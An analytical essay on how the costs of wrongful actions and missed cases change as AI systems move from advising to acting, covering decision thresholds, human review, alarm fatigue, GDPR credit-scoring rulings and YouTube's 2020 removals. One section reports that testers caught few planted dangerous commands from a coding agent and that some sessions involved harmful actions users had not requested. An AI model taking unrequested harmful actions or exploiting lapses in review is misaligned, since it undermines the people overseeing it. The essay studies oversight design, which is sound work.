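# How the costs of errors in AI decisions change as systems gain autonomy

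## Two kinds of error and the steps from advice to action

An AI system that sorts cases and responds to them can err in two ways. It can act on a case it should have left alone, as when a bank's software blocks an honest customer's payment, or fail to act on a case that called for action, as when the same software lets a fraud through. Adjusting a given system to make one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so its operator has to decide how much of each to accept.

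That decision depends on what the errors cost, which depends in turn on what the system is permitted to do. A fraud detector that lists suspicious payments for an analyst and one that blocks them automatically may run on the same model with the same accuracy. The same false alarm wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time in the first case and leaves a customer at a till with a refused card in the second. The two systems differ in autonomy, the extent to which a system's output takes effect without a person's decision. If the cost of errors rose in proportion to autonomy, an organisation could extend a system's powers a little, measure the damage and extrapolate. Whether the cost does rise this way affects when a system should ask before acting and how fast anyone should widen its powers.

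### The two errors, and what they cost

A false positive occurs when a system detects a condition that is absent, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that is present. Both terms describe findings, which may not lead to action. For example, an analyst may open a flagged payment, see that the customer is on holiday in Portugal, and let it through. Separate terms are therefore useful for errors that have consequences. A wrong action is a false positive that the system or a person has acted on, and a missed case is a false negative that nobody else corrects.

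A payment company will serve as the running example. Its figures are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The company handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its system sorts them like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reviewing a flag costs $4 of an analyst's time. Wrongly blocking an honest payment costs $60, and missing a fraud costs $500.

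The error rate is how often the system errs. This system gives a false positive on 2% of honest payments and a false negative on 20% of frauds, which makes 218 errors in all. Only 29% of its flags are right, because honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1. Switching the system off would reduce the errors to 100, all of them missed frauds, but would raise the company's fraud losses from $10,000 to $50,000. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows the error cost, meaning the harm and expense that follow from one error, whoever bears them.

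What do the 198 false positives cost? The table cannot settle that, because the answer depends on what happens to a flag. If an analyst opens it and clears the payment, the company is out $4. If the system blocks the payment and the block stands, the cost is $60, fifteen times as much. The model has not changed, and neither has the 2%. (How many false positives a real analyst would catch is a separate question, and the answer is not "all of them".)

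### The threshold for acting

Most such systems produce a probability first and a decision second. Let *p* be the probability that the condition is present, c_FP the cost of acting when it is absent, and c_FN the cost of holding back when it is present. Correct decisions cost nothing, for now. Then:

Expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and expected cost of holding back = *p* × c_FN.

Acting is cheaper when *p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

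The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If the payment system blocks payments by itself, the threshold is 60 / (60 + 500), or about 10.7%. A missed fraud costs more than eight times as much as a wrong block, so the system should block even a payment that is eight times more likely to be honest than fraudulent.

The idea is part of general decision theory, but machine learning researchers usually credit the formula to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a short paper on classifiers whose errors have unequal costs. His version also covers cases where correct decisions have costs or benefits of their own. There, c_FP is the extra cost of acting rather than holding back when the condition is absent, and c_FN is the extra cost of holding back rather than acting when it is present. He also let the costs vary from case to case. In his card-payment example, refusing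 an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudster gains $20, approving an honest payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraud loses the whole amount. With these figures, the probability of fraud above which a payment should be refused is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment. A model could therefore be right to approve a small payment and refuse a large one even if it considers both equally likely to be fraudulent.

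Software does not do this by default. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, and Elkan pointed out that this amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is correct only if the two errors have equal costs. A quarter of a century later, 0.5 is still the default in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, although according to its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, this is most likely not the best threshold for the task at hand. Elkan advised training the model on the data as they come and bringing in the costs only when turning its probabilities into decisions. A company that changes what its system may do can then change the threshold without retraining the model. This advice assumes that the probabilities are sound. Elkan warned that naive Bayes, a common family of classifiers, tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and a system with such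 extreme probabilities will cross any threshold too easily.

Language models, at least small ones, also have trouble with this separation. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on cases drawn from 20 datasets. Each model first gave a probability based on the evidence alone, then saw the same evidence again and chose whether to act or hold. Only the costs and the wording of the choice varied. When a false positive costs ten times as much as a false negative, the probability threshold for acting is 0.909. When the ratio is reversed, it is 0.091, so the right action could change even though the evidence didn't. Before further training, the models often made choices that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated, and some of those probabilities changed when the payoffs were shown. Another part of the study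 withheld one of the costs. In one case, a student is at risk of dropping out and a missed intervention costs 1,000, but the prompt doesn't give the cost of an unnecessary one. The right answer is to make no decision, because there is no threshold without both costs. Many organisations are in the same position without having noticed, because nobody has estimated the cost of one of the two errors.

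The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If greater authority made both errors ten times as expensive, losses would grow tenfold but the best threshold would stay the same, so the system's settings would not reflect the change. If authority raises only one of the costs, the threshold has to change. Suppose that the payment system only passes flags to an analyst, who always judges correctly. A needless flag then costs $4 and a missed fraud costs $500, so flagging is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above about 0.8%. Blocking is worthwhile only above 10.7%. If a company tunes the system to advise the analyst and then lets its flags block payments automatically, without changing the threshold, that threshold will be more than ten times too low.

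### Why the labels depend on the default

The same missed tumour, with the same harm to the patient, can be a false negative or a false positive, depending on what a program is designed to detect. Consider a program that looks for disease in chest scans. It flags suspicious scans, and the other patients go home. If it misses a tumour, the error is a false negative. A second program reads the same scans but looks for healthy patients. It clears those it finds and sends everyone else to a radiologist. If it clears the patient with the tumour, the error is a false positive, because the program wrongly identified the patient as healthy.

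The programs differ in their default, which is what happens if the program does nothing. If the flagging program crashes, sick patients go home unexamined, whereas if the clearing program crashes, the radiologist has to read the scans it would have cleared. Designers choose this default, often without thinking of it as a choice.

Renaming the errors doesn't change where the threshold should be. Suppose overlooking disease is ten times as bad as sending a healthy scan to the radiologist. The first program should flag a scan when the probability of disease exceeds 1/11, and the second should clear a scan when the probability of health exceeds 10/11. Both rules divide the scans in the same way. But the claim that false positives are the less serious error is true only of the first program, because a false positive in the second is a missed disease. Any claim that autonomy makes false positives,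 or false negatives, more serious therefore has to come with a statement of what the system looks for and what happens when it doesn't find it.

Costs must also be measured from a fixed baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the cost table for a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. The table charged 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for either correct decision. But refused applicants bring the bank no money whether or not they would have repaid, so both entries for refusing should be equal. The table includes the profit lost by refusing a good customer but omits the profit earned by accepting one. Elkan tested it on two imaginary banks. The first has one customer of each of the four kinds and ends up 4 worse off, while the second makes four good loans and ends up 4 better off. The true difference is 8, but the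 table gives 6. The mistake does not change the threshold for refusing a loan, which remains a one-in-six chance of default. It does distort comparisons of total cost between groups with different mixes of customers, such as when a company compares a small trial with a full launch. The payment example avoids this problem because every comparison covers the same 10,000 payments and counts a correctly handled payment as zero.

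### Five steps of autonomy

Between the analyst's list and the automatic block lie several intermediate arrangements. Five steps cover most of them:

| Step | What the system does | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Presents evidence or a probability | Shows the analyst a fraud score |
| Recommends | Proposes a particular action | Advises the analyst to block |
| Acts on approval | Prepares the action and carries it out once a person agrees | Blocks when the analyst clicks "yes" |
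| Acts unless stopped | Carries out the action unless a person objects in time | Blocks after ten minutes unless the analyst cancels |
| Acts alone | Carries out the action without waiting for anyone | Blocks at once and writes a log entry |

A system is advisory if its output takes effect only when a person adopts it, so every step up to and including "acts on approval" is advisory. The biggest change comes at the next step, where the system acts unless stopped. If the analyst is away, such a system blocks everything it has flagged, whereas one that needs approval blocks nothing.

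Such scales come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then divided the single scale according to the work that the machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one of these and much less so in another. The payment system gathers and analyses information without human help even when it only informs, and the five steps mostly describe who chooses the action and who carries it out. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so the analyst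 at "acts unless stopped" has a different job from the analyst at "recommends".

AI agents are programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These levels match the table only loosely. An approver signs off only on consequential actions or when the agent gets stuck, so the agent needs approval for some actions and takes the rest alone. An observer can read the logs and halt the whole agent with an emergency switch, but cannot stop individual actions.

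Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and this argument is more useful than their exact levels. They took one imaginary agent, with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economics of generative AI, and described how it would work at every level. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it sound like a skill. Treating autonomy as a design decision is better for understanding the harm errors do, because a highly skilled system that must ask before each step cannot turn a false positive into a wrong action on its own. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from reach. A system's level of autonomy therefore does not determine by itself how much harm its errors do. An agent that can only call a calculator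 may run unsupervised all day and do little harm, while one with access to many tools can do a good deal of harm with a single approved action.

Some engineers include an agent's reach in the definition of each level of autonomy. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help to run computer networks and cloud services, defines each level by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. Of the 13 working systems examined, one only read and summarised, seven investigated faults with tools, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. None demonstrated broad control with independent assurance. The survey acknowledges that companies do not publish everything they run, but in this field the published evidence becomes scarcer as agents gain authority.

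All these scales rank levels of autonomy, but none measures the distance between them. Feng and colleagues give an example of two levels that differ little in risk: an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to start earning money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. There are also doubts about how much a level predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow human-factors researcher, agreed with him that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. And since one scale has ten levels and another has five, the shape of a plot of error cost against level depends on how the levels are divided. Testing whether cost rises in proportion to autonomy requires something that can be counted, such as the fraction of a system's actions that no person checks before they take effect.

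## What human review does to each kind of error

It is easy to count the actions that no person checks, but harder to find out what the checks achieved, because people review in different ways. One analyst may release payments that the software wrongly flagged, while another looks for frauds that the software missed. Losing the first analyst would leave more legitimate payments blocked, and losing the second would let more fraud through.

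### Screening in series and in parallel

The arithmetic comes from an economics paper, Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984; final version 1986), on how an organisation should arrange people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a lower office examines every project and forwards the ones it likes to a higher office, so a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy", such as a market with two firms, a project that one firm turns down can still go to the other, so a single approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz compared the two to electrical circuits, with screeners in series in a hierarchy and in parallel in a polyarchy.

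Suppose that each screener approves a bad project with probability *a* and rejects a good one with probability *m*, and that the two err independently. In series, a bad project has to get past both screeners, which happens with probability *a*². A good project fails if either screener rejects it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)², or *m*(2 − *m*). In parallel, the formulas change places:

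| | One screener | Two in series | Two in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a bad project (false positive) | *a* | *a*² | *a*(2 − *a*) |
| Rejects a good project (false negative) | *m* | *m*(2 − *m*) | *m*² |

If both error rates are 10%, two screeners in series approve only 1% of bad projects but reject 19% of good ones. In parallel, they reject only 1% of good projects but approve 19% of bad ones. A second screener of the same quality therefore makes one error rarer and the other more common, and the arrangement determines which. (Sah and Stiglitz call approving a bad project a Type II error and rejecting a good one a Type I error, the reverse of the usual numbering for false positives and false negatives.)

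Sah and Stiglitz (1985) pointed out in a revised draft that the choice between requiring one approval and requiring both matters only when the two screeners disagree. If projects that split the screeners are worth undertaking on average, one approval should be enough; otherwise, the organisation should require both. When good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, parallel screening, which requires only one approval, does better if a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one.

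Applying this to software requires deciding what counts as the project. Suppose a company blocks a payment only if the software and the analyst both recommend blocking it. This is series screening if the project is the block, but parallel screening if the project is the payment, because either of them can let the payment through. Sah and Stiglitz found the same equivalence for vetoes. Projects that go ahead unless both screeners veto them have the same outcomes as they would under parallel approval. In what follows, the "project" is always the system's action, which in this example is the block.

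### What happens when the analyst leaves

The payment company's software wrongly flags 198 of 9,900 honest payments and misses 20 of 100 frauds. Suppose an analyst rechecks only the flagged payments, which is series screening. The analyst releases 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the flagged frauds. The company then blocks about 20 honest payments and misses 28 frauds: 20 that the software never flagged and 8 that the analyst released. If the company removes the analyst and lets every flag block a payment, wrongful blocks rise from about 20 to 198, while missed frauds fall from 28 to 20.

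Now suppose the analyst inspects all 10,000 payments without seeing the software's flags, and the company blocks a payment if either the analyst or the software flags it. This analyst catches 70% of frauds and wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments. Of the 20 frauds the software misses, the analyst finds 14, leaving 6. But the analyst also blocks about 97 honest payments the software had passed, bringing wrongful blocks to 295. Removing this analyst raises missed frauds from 6 to 20 and cuts wrongful blocks from 295 to 198.

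| Arrangement | Honest payments blocked | Frauds missed | Cost of errors | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 198 | 20 | $21,880 | $0 |
| Analyst rechecks flags (series) | 20 | 28 | $15,200 | $1,112 |
| Analyst inspects everything (parallel) | 295 | 6 | $20,700 | $40,000 |

So greater autonomy leads to more wrong actions and fewer missed cases if the company's staff were rechecking flags. The reverse is true if they were looking for frauds that the software had overlooked.

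A company would have someone recheck flags before having anyone read every payment, because rechecking saves more money than it costs. It costs $1,112 and prevents $6,680 in losses from errors, so dropping the analyst who does it would leave the company about $5,600 worse off. Reading every payment prevents only about $1,200 in losses, and it costs $40,000 if checking an unflagged payment takes the same $4 of time as reviewing a flag.

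Each arrangement correctly resolves disagreements between the analyst and the software. An analyst who rechecks only flagged payments releases about 186 of them, of which 8 (4.3%) are frauds. That is below the 10.7% threshold for blocking, so the company is right to let this analyst overrule the software. When an analyst inspects every payment, the probability of fraud is 10.9% if only the software objects and 12.6% if only the analyst does. Both are just above the threshold, so a single objection should be enough to block a payment.

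### Do reviewers err independently?

The formulas multiply error rates, which is valid only if the screeners err independently. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much this matters. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one positive finding, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent positive findings, it is 83.1%. But if the doctor reads the same scan in the same way as the AI, the second finding adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%.

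The payment example already assumes that the software and the analyst make some of the same mistakes. The analyst who inspects every payment wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones, while the analyst who rechecks flagged payments wrongly blocks 10% of the honest ones among them. The rate is higher because the honest payments the software flags mostly look like fraud, and they are likely to look like fraud to a person too. A company that assumed the two made errors independently would apply the 1% rate to the flagged payments and expect 2 wrongful blocks instead of 20.

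People who work with an AI often overlook this kind of dependence. Amin and colleagues modelled a person who has some information, sees an AI's estimate and combines the two as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and a person who neglects the correlation counts those clues twice.

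The model measures information by its precision, the inverse of the variance of the errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own information, τ_A that of the AI's, and T the sum of the three. The expected squared errors are then:

- Person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- Person who counts the overlap twice: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The term 1/T is the error that the person would make if the two sources really were independent. The rest is the price of the overlap. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 gives the following errors for a weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows and for a strong AI that has more of its own to offer:

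| | Weak AI (τ_A = 0.5, λ = 0.8) | Strong AI (τ_A = 2, λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Person with AI, counting the overlap twice | 0.528 | 0.350 |
| Person with AI, combining perfectly | 0.493 | 0.327 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse than they were without it. The strong AI helps a great deal, but it would do better alone because the person spoils some of its advantage. Amin and colleagues proved that an AI can make such a person worse only if more than half of its clues are ones the person already has. They also proved that as the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than the person does with its help, on the strong assumption that people never learn to use it better. Someone who allowed for the overlap in clues correctly would do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. The model has a single measure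 of error, so it does not separate wrong actions from missed cases, and the paper leaves measuring the overlap in real workplaces to future research.

### How many errors people catch

A reviewer can also fail by not looking. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 of them (89%).

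Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. This resembles alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings that are nearly always unnecessary.

Outside the experiment, users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't measure how well they catch dangerous commands. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a user with that approval rate could be stopping all of them or none, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But many of those rejections may come from users who wanted the work done differently, rather than from users who noticed a danger.

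Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission prompts. An agent that nominally needs approval to act may therefore take a large share of its actions without review, because its users have given it more autonomy.

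These results call for caution for several reasons. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the figures in an announcement that it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. Most importantly, the experiment measured only one kind of error. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped safe commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would have had a perfect catch rate. The figures therefore do not show which of the two had the lower total cost of errors.

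Anthropic also compared sessions from real use, rather than tests, that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a model graded the harm, and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work.

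The experiment allows a rough test of whether the testers and the automated check erred independently. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have stopped 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. The numbers are small, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Commands that were hard for the software to recognise as dangerous seem to have been hard for people too. If either could stop a command, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if the errors had been independent.

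The harm from removing reviewers depends heavily on their catch rate, the share *c* of the system's wrong actions that they stop. Removing them multiplies the wrong actions that take effect by 1 / (1 − *c*). In the payment example, analysts who release 90% of false alarms leave 20 wrongful blocks, and removing the analysts raises that number about tenfold, to 198. Fraud analysts may well be more careful than paid software testers, but if they released only 13.6% of false alarms, removing them would raise wrongful blocks from 171 to 198, an increase of 16%. At a catch rate of 5%, the number would rise from 188 to 198, so the company would be paying for reviews that prevent few wrongful blocks.

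Inattention can make some errors less common. An analyst who confirms every flag without reading it never releases a flagged fraud by mistake, so the company misses 20 frauds rather than 28. In parallel screening, however, inattention increases missed frauds, because an analyst who relaxes about payments the software has not flagged lets the frauds among them through.

### Does the final say keep people alert?

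The catch rate may change when an organisation gives its system more autonomy. In their 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz let each screener choose how good a project had to look before approving it. Screeners in series chose a lower standard than screeners in parallel, because each knew that the other would check the project too. Once standards adjust, series screening does not necessarily let through fewer bad projects than parallel screening. In a payment company, the software might be set to flag payments too freely because an analyst will check the flags, and the analyst might confirm too many of them because the software has already checked the payments.

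Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled the effort that people put into such decisions. An organisation chooses whether a worker or an AI has the final say. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, at no effort. The worker learns what the options are worth with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. The worker gains *b* from their own favourite option and β*b* from the organisation's favourite, where β is at most 1. The worker raises *e* until the marginal cost of further effort equals the marginal benefit, which is:

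- (1 − βE) × *b* if the worker has the final say
- (1 − E) × *b* if the AI has it

Since β is at most 1, the worker tries at least as hard with the final say as without it. Suppose *b* is 1, β is 0.5 and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, so its marginal cost is *e*. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the worker succeeds 60% of the time with the final say and 20% without it. If the AI improves to 90%, these figures fall to 55% and 10%. People therefore try less as the AI gets better, and the drop is larger when the AI has the final say.

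The advantage of giving the worker the final say depends on the worker and the organisation wanting different things. Even when the AI succeeds, a worker with authority can choose their own favourite over its recommendation, which makes the extra effort worthwhile. If the worker and the organisation want exactly the same thing (β = 1), the worker makes the same effort with or without authority. A fraud analyst with no personal interest in which payments go through may therefore be no more alert when given the final say.

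The model also implies that a better AI can leave an organisation worse off. Suppose the effort cost is the same, *b* is 1, and the worker's favourite option gives the organisation 80% of its best possible payoff. Without an AI, the worker makes full effort and the organisation gets that 80%. With an AI that has the final say and succeeds 37.5% of the time, the organisation gets only about 69%, because the AI doesn't fully make up for the drop in the worker's effort. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to make the organisation better off. Athey and colleagues concluded that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its people working.

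However, the basic version of the model leaves out much of a reviewer's job. Its AI either finds the best option or finds nothing, so the worker never has to catch a mistake that the AI presents confidently. Claude Code users had the final say, yet the testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. This may be because users have views about how a piece of work should be done, which give them a reason to read a plan, but few views about any single command.

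The share of errors that reviewers catch at one level of autonomy may not hold at the next. If reviewers try less hard once the system no longer waits for their approval, the company will catch fewer errors than it would expect from its earlier records.

### When advice counts as a decision

If people nearly always follow a system's advice, it is hard to tell whether the system is advising or deciding. European courts have had to settle this question because of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

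SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores it calculates to predict whether people will repay loans. An applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the details secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether calculating a credit score was already a decision under Article 22. It held that the word "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation, which was plainly automated. The remaining question was how a score affected the applicant. The German court that referred the case said banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role"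 in the granting of credit.

The CJEU was concerned about a gap in the law. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and the right to contest the decision.

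On the five-step scale of autonomy, a credit score only informs a decision. The CJEU looked beyond that formal role to how the banks used the score. But its test concerns reliance, which is different from the catch rate. A bank could follow an accurate score in almost every case and still correct most of its few errors, while a bank that often overruled its scores at random could catch hardly any.

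The finding about refusals also concerned only poor scores. A bank that checks income as well as the score can turn down an applicant whose score is wrongly good, but an applicant with a wrongly poor score will almost always be refused. If the system is looking for bad risks, the bank therefore corrects some of its false negatives but very few of its false positives. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the score and the bank's own checks screen refusals in parallel, since either is enough to refuse a loan.

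German courts have since disagreed about how to establish that a score played a determining role in a decision, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed this role because of SCHUFA's central place in the credit market and left SCHUFA to rebut the presumption. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific evidence that the score had determined the individual decision. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the original case, ruled in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the bank argued that the score was only one factor among many, including income and existing debts, but the court found that the bank's reliance on it was enough for Article 22 to apply.

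PayTechLaw advises lenders that don't want the score to have a determining role to document a full assessment in which it plays only a supporting part. Such records would show how often staff departed from the score, but not the share of errors they caught, because the records omit errors that nobody noticed. To estimate that share, a bank would have to plant known errors among its cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many its staff found.

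## How the cost of a false positive changes

When software only advises, a false positive wastes the time of the person reading the advice, worth $4 a flag in the payment example. An analyst who opens 278 flags and finds 198 of them wrong also has good reason to doubt the next one, which may be a real fraud.

### False alarms make people doubt true ones

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured this doubt in 32 students who had two jobs to do at once. With a joystick, they kept a drifting target in the middle of a box. They also watched a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided. The other three heard a spoken alarm, which was perfect for one group, often silent when it should have sounded for another, and often wrong when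 it did sound for the last:

| Alarm | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 normal trials) | Time to respond to a failure | Time to respond to a true alarm | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

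The detection score measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, with higher scores being better. Each faulty alarm was right in 48 of the 80 trials, but only the one prone to false alarms made students clearly worse at detecting failures on the gauge than having no alarm. It never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. They seem to have kept watching the gauge anyway, since they steered the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even in trials where their own alarm stayed silent.

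These students acted on 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% among students with a perfect alarm and 100% among those whose alarm was prone to misses. But they took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge first. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms slow people down than that they make people disbelieve true ones. It was also small, with eight students per group, and its conditions were easier than those in most workplaces. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a fraud analyst may wait weeks to learn that a released payment was fraudulent. In addition, 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true, compared with only 29% of the payment system's flags.

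Alarm fatigue can also lead people to approve things they should reject. The testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved more of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. So a tired fraud analyst might, without much thought, release flagged transactions and let fraud through, or confirm the flags and block honest customers.

Either habit can cost far more than the time spent on reviews. Suppose frequent false alarms lead the analyst to release 20% of the flagged frauds instead of 10%. Eight more frauds get through, at a cost of $4,000. That is about $20 for each of the 198 false positives, five times the $4 spent opening each flag.

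### From a wasted review to a wrongful block

If the system blocks payments by itself, a customer whose card fails because of a false positive has to find out why, call the company and show that the payment was genuine. Customers who use another card instead may never complain, so the company also no longer learns of many of its mistakes.

The table below compares series screening, in which the analyst rechecks every flag, with the system blocking on its own. It counts all the review time as time spent on false positives, because nobody would need to recheck flags that were always right.

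| | Analyst rechecks flags | System blocks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 278 flags | $1,112 | $0 |
| Wrongful blocks | $1,188 | $11,880 |
| **All false-positive costs** | **$2,300** | **$11,880** |
| Missed frauds | $14,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$16,300** | **$21,880** |

The system makes the same 198 false positives in both columns, but the average cost of one rises from under $12 to $60. The total cost of errors rises by only a third, because the analyst is no longer there to release real frauds by mistake.

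More generally, let *r* be the cost of review for each false positive, *c* the catch rate and *w* the cost of a wrong action. A false positive then costs:

- *r* + (1 − *c*) × *w* with review
- *w* without it

Ending the review therefore makes false positives more expensive whenever *w* is greater than *r*/*c*. In the payment example, *r* is $5.62 and *c* is 0.9, so the threshold is about $6.24.

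The company as a whole breaks even at a higher figure, about $29 per wrongful block. Below that, dropping the analyst would save money, because the company would avoid $1,112 in review and $4,000 in wrongly released frauds. At $15 a block, for instance, autonomy would make false positives more expensive but still lower the company's total costs. Most of the $29 comes from the analyst's mistakes rather than the analyst's time. If alarm fatigue doubled those mistakes, as in the calculation above, the break-even point would rise to about $51, not far below the actual cost of $60.

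These sums include everyone's losses, but a company may count only its own. Suppose the company bears $20 of the $60, in phone calls and lost business, and the customer bears the other $40, in time and embarrassment. The company then gains about $1,550 by dropping the analyst, while its customers lose about $7,100. The company could run a careful trial, measure its own costs correctly and still choose an arrangement that raises the total cost.

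### YouTube's removals in 2020

In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic left YouTube with fewer reviewers, the company let its software remove many videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The software normally sends suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). YouTube could have removed only the videos its remaining staff had time to check, but that would have left more harmful videos online.

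| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated (approximate) | 41,000 | 163,000 |

The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal figures from the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, and the success rates from YouTube. The last row is the number of appeals multiplied by the success rate.

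Removals doubled, but successful appeals roughly quadrupled. Even so, YouTube reinstated only 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second quarter, which is a minimum for the share it removed wrongly. Uploaders appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, even though appeals had become twice as likely to succeed, so many people with a good case evidently did not appeal. About half of appeals succeeded in the second quarter, but the share of mistakes among all removals was probably lower, because people who have broken the rules have less reason to appeal. The number of wrongful removals was probably between 163,000 and 5.7 million, a range too wide to be a useful estimate.

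The missing reviewers explain only part of the increase. YouTube also chose to remove videos more broadly, particularly for violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted lower accuracy and removals more than tripled. It considered leaving a harmful video online worse than taking down a harmless one, but did not quantify the harm of either.

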